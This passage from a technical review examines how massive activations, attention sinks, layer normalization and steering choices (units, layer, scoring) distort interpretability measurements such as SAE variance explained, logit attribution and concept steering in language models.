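For example, if PC1 accounts for 97% of the variance and the SAE misses 14% of the rest, the total FVU is 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042, so the SAE appears to explain about 99.6% of the variance. These are close to the real figures for GPT-2, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model Delisle and Tan checked.

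| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The usual score ranks the Qwen SAE first and the Gemma-2-9B SAE last, but outside PC1, the Qwen SAE is the worst in the table and the Gemma-2-9B SAE is better than three of the others. Using the usual score to decide which model's SAE to trust would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

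The score can also change a lot when the SAE's quality barely changes. Delisle and Tan tested a publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths. It explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token texts but only 88.1% on 2,049-token texts. Outside PC1, however, the share of variance it left unexplained fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. First tokens made up a smaller share of the longer texts, so PC1 accounted for less of the variance and raised the score less.

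An SAE can have a high FVU outside PC1 and still have learned something. In GPT-2, the SAE left 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, while a standard principal component analysis with the same number of active components left at least 36%. "Content" is only a label for whatever lies outside PC1, and some of it may have little to do with the meaning of the text.

### Repairs and their limits

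Delisle and Tan's main fix is to bypass PC1 by subtracting each activation's PC1 component, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the component back before the activation returns to the model. This preserves the signal the model's attention sinks depend on without requiring the SAE to reconstruct it. In the affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

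The bypass also improved reconstruction, but the improvement was large only in Qwen-2.5-7B, where error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the extra prediction loss from using the SAE's reconstruction fell by 44%. In the other models, the error fell by 0.8% to 4.9%. The improvement probably comes from freed capacity, since the standard SAEs in three models used about 63 of their 64 active features to help rebuild PC1 on tokens with massive activations.

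The bypass has several limits:

- It requires training a new SAE, and it leaves PC1 as one extra number that the features don't explain.
- The share of all features that recur stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the instability across the whole dictionary has some other cause.
- Probes that used 20 SAE features to classify texts changed by less than one percentage point on average.
- When one language model described the top features and another used the descriptions to predict where they were active, accuracy rose in the most affected models but fell in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

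For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan suggest removing PC1-aligned features from the importance ranking. This excluded between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. The SAE doesn't change, so its FVU is as misleading as before. The filter also removes the few features that point directly along PC1, even though they are the most reproducible.

The filtered rankings gave better features for at least one practical task. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and edited them to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". Filtering raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only from 0% to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-160M, neither ranking produced features that worked.

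Dropping the first token is simpler, but whether it works depends on the model. The table gives PC1's share of the variance in texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

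Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the fix works only if the text begins with the BOS token. Without that token, massive activations apparently form at other positions too. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* traces a model's reliance on BOS to how the model was trained, so researchers can't assume that a rule about the first position in one model holds in another.

The Gemma figure may reflect a fault in the test. PC1's share fell to 14.9% when Delisle and Tan removed special tokens by name, which suggests that BOS was often not in the position they dropped. Padding at the start of shorter texts would explain this. It would also explain why dropping the first position had no effect when the limit was 512 tokens, since few texts were that long.

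Norm filtering removes tokens with unusually long vectors from the SAE's training data. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, this worked slightly better than the standard method. Across all tokens, though, the SAE's squared error was 3.5 times the total variance, because it had never learned to reconstruct the long vectors. Putting its reconstructions back into the model would damage the model's predictions.

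Whitening rescales the activations so that different directions have similar variances. It reduced the error outside PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B by 39.4%, slightly more than a bypass with the same number of coefficients did. But the total error rose to 2.4 times the standard value, so whitening is a poor choice if the reconstruction has to replace the original activation.

### Released dictionaries and less affected models

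Some widely used public SAEs are hardly affected. Delisle and Tan divided the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means the total FVU does not understate the error outside PC1. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

For Qwen Scope, the median ratio was 98.8, but that figure makes the SAEs look worse than they are. Their developers had removed tokens with extreme values before training and hadn't published the cutoff. When Delisle and Tan removed such tokens from the early and middle layers, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio fell to about 1.03. A researcher who didn't know about the filter could wrongly conclude that the SAEs were useless.

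Delisle and Tan found the most reproducible top features in their SAEs for the Gemma-2 models, where 87% and 92% recurred. Across all ten models, fewer top features recurred when PC1 explained more of the variance (correlation −0.93). Reproducibility also depended on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 explained only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred without any repair.

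The Gemma result depends on how researchers measure importance. One common shortcut estimates a feature's importance without removing it, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss. With that ranking, only 16% of Gemma-2-9B's top 50 features recurred, compared with 58% for its whole dictionary.

Extreme activations also distort crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two sets of activations at once to compare layers or stages of training. In Pythia-1.4B, only 3% to 4% of the top 50 crosscoder features recurred, compared with 83% to 93% after a PC1 bypass. In the image model DINOv2, an SAE explained 98.7% of the variance overall but missed 34% of the variance outside PC1. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, the SAE explained almost the same share of variance overall as outside PC1.

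### Similarity scores and random directions

A few channels with very large values can also dominate cosine similarity. In 2021, several years before researchers studied the effect in SAEs, Timkey and van Schijndel called such channels rogue dimensions. They found that one of the 768 channels in GPT-2's final layer supplied about 76% of the expected similarity between two random tokens.

A large average vector also inflates cosine similarity. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged GPT-2's activations for each of 1,000 common tokens. At the end of the network, the overall average had a length of 379, and a typical token's average was only 115 away from it. Two such tokens that differ from the overall average in unrelated ways still have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Subtracting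 the overall average first reduces the similarity to about zero.

Another common correction is to rescale every channel to the same variance, but this can remove real information. Adler and colleagues measured how much of the variation between activations depends on which token the model is reading. Rescaling raised this share from 40% to 90% at the input to GPT-2, but lowered it from 52% to 32% in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, because the channels with large values there were the ones that distinguished the tokens.

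Extreme values can also distort comparisons with random directions, a common baseline. A random direction overlaps slightly with every principal component of the activations, so if PC1 has 97% of the total variance, it supplies about 97% of the variance along a random direction, on average.

Delisle and Tan used single directions in Llama-3.1-8B to predict how surprising the next token would be. The better random directions explained 32% of the variation in surprise, the same as PC1. When they allowed only random directions perpendicular to PC1, the figure fell below 1%. A researcher who compared a newly found direction with ordinary random ones could dismiss a real signal, because ordinary random directions partly overlap with PC1.

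### Attention maps in translation models

Translation researchers often use attention maps to see which source words a model relies on for each word of a translation. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) examined Meta's NLLB-200 translation model on 1,000 English sentences translated into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Special tokens, mainly the one that marks the end of the sentence, received 78% to 87% of the attention, while ordinary words and word pieces received 9% to 17%.

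Mutisya and Mugane set the attention on special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero, then rescaled the rest to sum to one. They report that a "similarity" score rose from 36.7% to 70.7% and conclude that unfiltered maps understate similarity by almost half. But the score measures how evenly attention is spread over the source tokens, so removing a sink, a token that draws most of the attention, raises it almost automatically. Suppose a sentence has 22 tokens, and the last one gets 83% of the attention while the others share the rest equally. The score is about 26% with the sink and 100% without it, although the model processes the words identically in both cases.

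The model also scored higher when it continued from a correct translation than when it continued from its own output. Filtering widened this gap from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, mostly because both scores rose. The higher score was 1.28 times the lower one before filtering and 1.31 times afterwards.

By Mutisya and Mugane's own definition, a lower score means more concentrated attention, but they interpret the lower score as a sign that attention is more spread out when the model continues from its own output.

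Filtering still shows how a model distributes its attention among words, but it hides the total attention those words received. After rescaling, a head that gives words 1% of its attention looks as active as one that gives them 90%. Researchers who publish filtered maps should also report the share of attention the filter removed.

### When the extreme values matter, and when they don't

Although PC1 distorts measurements, models depend on it. When Delisle and Tan fixed every token's PC1 component at the average value, Qwen-2.5-7B's loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 2.60 to 4.61. When they used a separate average for each position, Llama's loss stayed at 2.60, so its PC1 component seems to carry little information beyond position. Qwen's loss still rose to 4.44, perhaps because its massive activations don't always fall at the same positions.

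SAE features that rebuild PC1 can therefore reflect something real in the model. This matters for dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues against treating them as training failures, which researchers sometimes do. Delisle and Tan report that the paper found pairs of dense features in Gemma Scope that point in opposite directions along PC1.

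An accurate SAE would need such pairs because a feature's strength can't be negative, so one feature has to represent values above the average and another values below it. Dense features along PC1 can be a faithful description of the model, even if they carry little information about the meaning of the text.

Some tools also work well despite PC1. Delisle and Tan trained probes on whole activation vectors to classify texts by topic, sentiment or emotion. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Using PC1 alone gave 38% to 40% accuracy, not much better than the about 35% expected from guessing. Unlike a score such as FVU, a probe can learn to ignore a direction that doesn't help with classification.

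A test by Adler and colleagues might seem to show that structural tokens matter little. They replaced each head's attention with its average pattern over a large text collection and used the averages to predict how the model's representation of each common token changes from layer to layer. The predictions were accurate in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the true values, but failed in Llama-3.2-3B, where the average was 0.50.

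Of the 50 tokens whose errors grew most in Llama-3.2-3B, 43 were newlines, punctuation or other tokens at the edges of clauses. Adler and colleagues removed 67 newline, space and punctuation tokens from the set of 1,000 and repeated the analysis. The predictions still failed, with an average similarity of 0.43, and the largest errors were now on words such as "but", "is" and "the". They traced most of the extra error to about 25 of the 8,192 units in one MLP.

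The test rules out one explanation for one failure. It doesn't show that the successful predictions were free of sink effects, because the first position, which received 65% of all attention in Llama-3.2-3B, stayed in the analysis throughout.

A more direct check was to hold the rogue dimensions at their average values during the predictions. In Qwen-3-14B, the main method's average similarity barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83. But a simpler method, which used the same attention pattern in every layer, improved from 0.11 to 0.62. The main method was still better, but the extreme values had made its advantage look more than three times as large.

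## How does layer normalization distort attributions to model components?

Direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component adds to a token's logit, works because the final residual stream vector is a sum with one part per component. But the model normalizes that vector before computing the logits, and the scale it divides by depends on all the components together. Researchers usually keep the scale fixed at its value from the original run, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does. This makes the parts add up, but it leaves out any effect a component has by changing the scale.

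### Attribution and direct effect

Let r be the residual stream vector after the last layer, c the output of one component, and u the column of the output matrix for the token of interest. The final normalization divides by a scale σ(r), so the token's logit is r · u / σ(r). (Normalization also multiplies by learned weights, and LayerNorm subtracts a mean, but those steps are linear and can go into u.) Direct logit attribution uses the original scale:

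DLA(c) = c · u / σ(r)

The direct effect is the change in the logit when a researcher subtracts the component from the final vector and recomputes the scale:

DE(c) = r · u / σ(r) − (r − c) · u / σ(r − c)

Suppose the final vector is (3, 4), the component wrote (0, 4), and the logit is the first coordinate after RMSNorm. The component wrote nothing along the first axis, so its attribution is 0. The root mean square of (3, 4) is about 3.54, which gives a logit of 0.849. Without the component, the vector is (3, 0), its root mean square is about 2.12, and the logit is 1.414. The component's direct effect is the difference, about −0.57. It lowered the logit by making the vector longer, and the attribution doesn't include this effect.

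Subtracting one formula from the other gives the size of the error:

DLA(c) − DE(c) = (r − c) · u × (1/σ(r − c) − 1/σ(r))

The error in a component's attribution scales with the other components' total contribution to the token's logit, so it can be much larger than the component's own contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 logits, the other components contribute 15, and removing the head makes their contributions 2% larger. The others then gain 0.3 logits, so the head's direct effect is −0.2 logits and its attribution of +0.1 has the wrong sign.

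Direct effects have a drawback too, because they don't sum to the logit. In the two-dimensional example, the rest of the vector is (3, 0), and its attribution and direct effect are both 0.849. The two attributions sum to the logit, but the two direct effects sum to only 0.28. Attribution is a reasonable way to divide a logit among the components that produced it. The artifact arises when someone treats a component's attribution as the effect of removing that component.

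### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the scale were the same for every input, the two formulas would agree. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all four sizes of GPT-2 to work with a constant scale. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average at the time of replacement. Changing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned for a few steps in between. They also added a penalty that kept the spread of the activations similar across token positions. The process took 1.5 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 26 for the largest.

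Fine-tuning changes a model even if the LayerNorms stay, so Baroni and colleagues also trained control models for the same number of steps without the replacements or the penalty. The table gives the average prediction loss on The Pile, a large mixed text collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed |
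|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

GPT-2 Large shows why the control is useful. Its loss rose by 0.081, but 0.073 of that also appeared in the control, so removing LayerNorm added only about 0.009. Relative to the control, removal raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models and 0.02 in GPT-2 XL. Longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference, which suggests that LayerNorm gives these models a small but lasting benefit.

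On unfiltered text from The Pile, the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Baroni and colleagues traced the difference to three of the 10,000 samples, which contained characters such as form feeds and tabs that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The loss on some tokens reached 5 million. Normalization limits the length of the final vector, and therefore how extreme the logits can get, but the altered model no longer has that limit.

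### How large the attribution error is

Baroni and colleagues computed the attribution and direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They defined the error as the average absolute difference between attribution and direct effect, divided by the average absolute direct effect. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%), 58% in the fine-tuned control and 0% in the version without LayerNorm.

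The error is zero when the scale is constant because the two formulas are then identical. The 49% is more informative, but it is an average over heads and tokens, so individual attributions may be off by more or less than that. It also depends on what replaces the component. Subtracting a head's entire output changes the scale more than swapping in a typical output would, so swapping would probably give a smaller error.

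Attributions can also show the right pattern with the wrong magnitudes, so they may rank strong components correctly even when they don't show exactly how much each one matters. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared neuron outputs, multiplied by the output matrix, with direct effects measured by replacing only the path from each neuron to the logits. The results were almost the same except in magnitude.

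### A shortcut that did not improve

Researchers expected removing LayerNorm to help with attribution patching as well. Activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another, requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient of the output.

Layer normalization is an obvious possible cause when gradient-based estimates are poor. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The estimate would therefore miss the effect of a large change that starts out in that direction.

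Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. They used 480 indirect object identification prompts, which mention two people, repeat one name and call for the other. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching works especially badly. Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference (the average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers), so LayerNorm doesn't seem to be the main source of the error there.

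The softmax in attention may also distort attributions, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two tokens with identical value vectors. If a researcher suppresses either token's score, softmax shifts the weight to the other token and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is close to zero, although suppressing both would change the output.

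Edin and colleagues also hold the normalization scale constant when they compute gradients, but they treat this as a correction, while Baroni and colleagues treat a constant scale as the cause of an error. These positions are compatible because they concern different quantities. Holding the scale constant isolates what a component itself contributes, while recomputing it also includes how normalization offsets the component's removal.

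### Changes in first tokens, sinks and confidence

In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw the length of the first token's vector jump from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, the length stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. Their penalty on uneven activations encouraged this, but the jump also disappeared in runs without the penalty.

Attention sinks were more persistent. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This fits the earlier evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations, even though normalization helps create the constant vector that many heads use as a sink.

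The removal also disabled a group of neurons that depend on the normalization scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. Like the component (0, 4) in the two-dimensional example, they lengthen the vector, so normalization shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident without favouring any token. With the scale held fixed, some of these neurons lost most of their effect.

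In the original GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activation of any of the top three confidence neurons with its average increased the loss. In the LayerNorm-free version, doing so had no effect. The LayerNorm-free model was also overconfident. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print 0.0019 instead of 0.019, but their confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) They suspect that the confidence neurons' loss of effect explains only part of the overconfidence.

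Direct logit attribution would be a poor tool for finding the neurons that control a model's confidence. It gives them scores near zero because they have little direct effect on any particular token's logit.

### Self-repair through the final normalization

Normalization can also mislead researchers who use ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This effect, called self-repair, makes an important component look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that some self-repair happens without any other component responding.

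If ablating a head changes the final scale from S to S′, and no later component reacts, the token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in the head's attribution)

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.3 and the second is −0.51, so ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.21, even though the head contributed 0.5. The scale usually falls after an ablation because components tend to write in similar directions, so removing one shortens the vector.

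Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating a head in Pythia-160M changed the layer normalization scale on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The scale fell on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head, which had no attention or MLP layers after it, setting its output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had contributed positively to that logit.

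Across several models, they estimated that normalization compensated for about 30% of a head's contribution in many layers, though they warn that this figure is rough. Single tokens gave extreme values, so they capped each percentage between 0 and 100. Their list of key findings describes the 30% as a possible share of the self-repair rather than of the head's contribution.

In more recent measurements, normalization plays a smaller role. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that copy the right name in the two-name task and measured the gap between the two names' logits. They then split the repair into weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, changes in all other components, and the effect of final normalization. The table shows the results in logits for six Pythia models.

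| Model | Contribution removed | Total repair | Repair from normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.864 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 1.021 | 0.045 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.028 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.412 | 0.065 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.268 | 0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.270 | 0.049 |

Layer normalization made up for between 1% and 15% of the contribution removed by ablation. In GPT-2 XL, it never restored more than 0.21 logits, and it made the damage slightly worse when more than about 140 heads were ablated.

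These figures don't directly contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The normalization term grows with the quantity it multiplies, and the two papers measured different quantities. Gupta and colleagues measured a gap of about 4 to 5 logits between two names, while Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's whole logit, which can be much larger. The newer figures also come from a single task with templated sentences.

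The distortion also depends on the type of intervention. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked models whether statements were true or false. They shifted the activations of key neurons towards the values from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and in some tests well past them. In the neurons they audited in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the later neurons' response, and in half of the comparisons its effect was in the wrong direction. Some neurons also switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, which a change of scale can't cause.

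Ahmad and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to deletion. Deleting a value usually shortens the vector, while swapping it for another may not, so they still recommend a control that freezes the normalization scale in deletion experiments.

Freezing the normalization scale can make genuine repair easier to find. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small by removing the main name-copying heads and checking which other heads became more important. With normal LayerNorm, their method ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time. The backup signal became sharper when they froze the scale. If rescaling had created the signal, freezing should have weakened it.

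### Reading the middle of the model with the final normalization

For a vector h from an earlier layer, the logit lens computes

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

where LayerNorm is the model's final normalization and W is the output matrix. This amounts to assuming that all later layers add nothing. If they add a similar vector to every token, for example, the model can depend on that constant part, and the lens leaves it out. Massive activations cause a related problem, because the lens normalizes the vector before the last layers have cancelled them.

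*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how much more the logit lens favoured some tokens than the model's final output did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although one model is about 75 times larger. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half the layers.

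Their alternative, the tuned lens, first passes the vector through a learned matrix A and adds a learned vector b, with separate values for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A h + b)

The tuned lens trains A and b to make the result match the model's final output. This reduced the bias and gave much better predictions. But it measures how well a linear step can predict the final answer from a given layer, which is not the same as what the model would answer if it stopped there.

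The choice of lens doesn't always affect the conclusion. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that switching to the tuned lens made no significant difference in a small check with 100 prompts and one training seed.

The choice of normalization scale can greatly change the attribution to a component. Gupta and colleagues applied the logit lens after each layer and found that four smaller Pythia models favoured the right name more strongly partway through than at the end. Later layers may be correcting an overshoot, but a reading can also fall because the vector gets longer. For example, if (3, 4) grows to (3, 8), the first coordinate divided by the vector's root mean square drops from 0.85 to 0.50, although the 3 hasn't changed.

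Gupta and colleagues separated the two effects and found that suppression by later heads couldn't explain the whole decline. The peak also depended on what the right name was compared with. When they compared it with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name, the score was highest at the final layer in every model.

### From GPT-2 to the model under audit

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and other small models with LayerNorm. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm. RMSNorm also divides by a scale that every component affects, so the same formulas apply, but the 49% error is specific to attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Researchers still use the fixed-scale method on newer models. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) applies it to Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, calls it "an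 approximation, not an identity", and checks the results with a tuned lens.

Later work on removing normalization has also stayed close to GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports that removing all 25 LayerNorms from a GPT-2-sized model with a different attention function raised its loss by 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes a gentler method that works on all four GPT-2 sizes. One version gets similar losses but keeps the final LayerNorm to stabilize the scale, so it would still have the attribution error, which arises there.

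Even if removing LayerNorm works on a current model, an auditor can't simply study the altered copy in place of the original. The LayerNorm-free GPT-2 models have different first-token vectors, fewer attention sinks, inactive confidence neurons and worse calibration, and the largest one fails badly on a few rare inputs. A mechanism that works through the normalization scale could be present in the deployed model and missing from the copy.

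An auditor can measure the attribution error on the original model, without a copy, because the formulas for attribution and direct effect use only the final vector, the component's output and the output matrix. The auditor can then investigate the components where the two results disagree.

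## When do units, layer choice or answer format produce a probing or steering result?

The result of a steering experiment depends on the size of the added vector, the layer that receives it and the method of scoring the output. Each choice can create a pattern that looks like a property of the model. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested how much such choices matter for four claims borrowed from neuroscience, using 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters.

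### Steerability that seems to grow with model size

The main claim concerned steering a model towards a concept such as Paris. Wu and colleagues averaged the model's activations on a few sentences about Paris, subtracted the average on neutral sentences, and added the result to the model's activations while it processed an unrelated prompt.

One steering experiment first used common default settings. It multiplied the raw difference vector by the same number in every model, added it at a fixed relative depth, and measured the probability of the target word's first token. With these settings, the effect rose steadily across five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which made larger models look easier to steer.

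But the same multiplier doesn't produce the same relative change in every model's activations. The raw vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual stream's length, with no clear relation to model size. This makes the raw results hard to compare across models, although such irregular variation can't by itself explain a steady rise.

Wu and colleagues then expressed strength as a fraction of the residual stream's length:

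h′ = h + c ‖h‖ d̂

Here d̂ is the steering direction scaled to length one, ‖h‖ is the length of the residual stream vector at that layer, and c is the chosen fraction. With c = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the residual stream vector in any model.

They also changed the score to the log-probability of target words minus that of control words, such as Paris words minus Tokyo words. A concept passed if its direction raised this score, the control concept's direction lowered it, and random directions did neither. They chose the layer and steering strength using 18 of 24 concepts and scored the six held-out concepts.

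At a fixed depth of two-thirds and c = 1, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed, in order from the smallest model to the largest, which could be mistaken for a decline with model size. With held-out selection, the shares were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%. The average effect was positive in every model and rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73.

### How much the flat trend proves

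That interval includes zero, but it is also consistent with a moderate trend. The largest of the five models is about 4.5 doublings bigger than the smallest, so a slope of 0.73 would add about 3.3 to the smallest model's effect of 9.4. Wu and colleagues say that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

The interval is also too narrow for a question about model size. Wu and colleagues computed it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it shows how the slope might change with other concepts, not with other models. The five models' average effects were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. An ordinary regression on those averages gives nearly the same slope, 0.30, but its 95% interval runs from about −3.7 to +4.3, which includes both a steep fall and a steep rise.

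Wu and colleagues also tried to find out which correction removed the trend by keeping the new score and varying the units and the selection method. With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 (−0.02 to +0.62). With both corrections, it was +0.31 (−2.87 to +4.05). The second interval is about eight times as wide as the one in the main analysis, which they attribute to using three test prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the prompts would normally widen an interval by about 40% at most, so something else probably contributed.

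They conclude that correcting any one of the choices removes the trend. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every version used the new score. It tests changing the score alone, but not changing the units or the selection method alone. The corrections also made the slope less certain without making it smaller.

The better-supported conclusion is that raw steering results can't be compared across models. Wu and colleagues point out that the steering literature doesn't claim that steerability emerges with scale. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive activation addition (CAA) became less effective as models grew from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. CAA builds a vector from pairs of examples that do and don't show a behaviour.

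### No layer or strength suits every model

All five Qwen3 models did best at 80% of their depth, but that was the deepest of the three layers in the main search, so the optimum could be later. Ali and colleagues found early-to-middle layers most effective for refusal in Llama 2. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose layers separately for seven behaviours and four models. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and a Mistral model, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vectors at about two-thirds depth, a common choice that would suit only the Qwen model in Raj's comparison.

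Steering strength is just as hard to choose in advance. Wu and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they increased the strength, c. In one example, with a Paris vector at c = 0.2, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a fluent story about a morning coffee with the Eiffel Tower outside the window. At c = 0.35, it only repeated "Parisian" and "Paris France". The main search covered strengths from 0.25 to 4, so most of that range was above the strength at which this text broke down. A score based on the probabilities of a few words can miss this kind of breakdown.

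### Number neurons, a world map and language neurons

Results for the other three claims were mixed. Wu and colleagues showed each model the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for neurons whose activity depended on the number. Every model had neurons that tracked the number closely, and the best neuron in each model had a held-out correlation between 0.68 and 0.98.

Wu and colleagues' selection method affected whether these neurons rose steadily or peaked at a preferred number. A neuron that peaks at 20 has a linear correlation with the number close to zero, because its activity rises over half the range and falls over the other half. Ranking neurons by linear correlation therefore put no peaked neurons at the top in any model. When the neurons were ranked by how well a curve fitted their activity, peaked neurons made up as much as 43% of the top 30, though there were few or none in most Qwen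 models.

The world map was the most consistent result. In all 17 models, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of 45 cities from activations, explaining 43% to 68% of the variance, compared with almost none after the labels were shuffled. Wu and colleagues say the map is robust because decoding involves no intervention and no choice of operating point. But they chose the probe's layer and settings by held-out performance, and this selection may partly explain the consistency. The shuffled labels rule out a chance fit, but measuring how much the city names alone contribute would require a comparison with an untrained network.

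One study used gradients to rank neurons by their importance for Chinese or English, then ablated the top-ranked neurons and measured the loss on both languages. Removing Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while removing English neurons clearly hurt English more in only five. With neurons ranked by activity instead, in nine models, the effect was clear in seven for each language. By these counts, the difference between the languages disappeared, although it was reported as a reversal. The test set had only 12 sentences per language.

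Selection had an even larger effect on single neurons. Wu and colleagues searched for the neuron that best distinguished each concept and measured the gap between its average activity on that concept and on others, in standard deviations. The gap was about 6 on the data used to choose the neuron but about 2 on new data, and for several concepts it fell below the level for made-up concepts. Neuroscientists call choosing and measuring on the same data circular analysis. Setting one of these neurons to a high value damaged the output without producing the concept, although a direction across many neurons did steer the model.

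### Turning a vector and lengthening it

Even in comparable units, adding a vector does two things at once. Suppose a token's activation has length r and cosine similarity q with a steering direction of length one. Adding a times that direction gives

new length = √(r² + 2arq + a²)

new cosine = (rq + a) / new length

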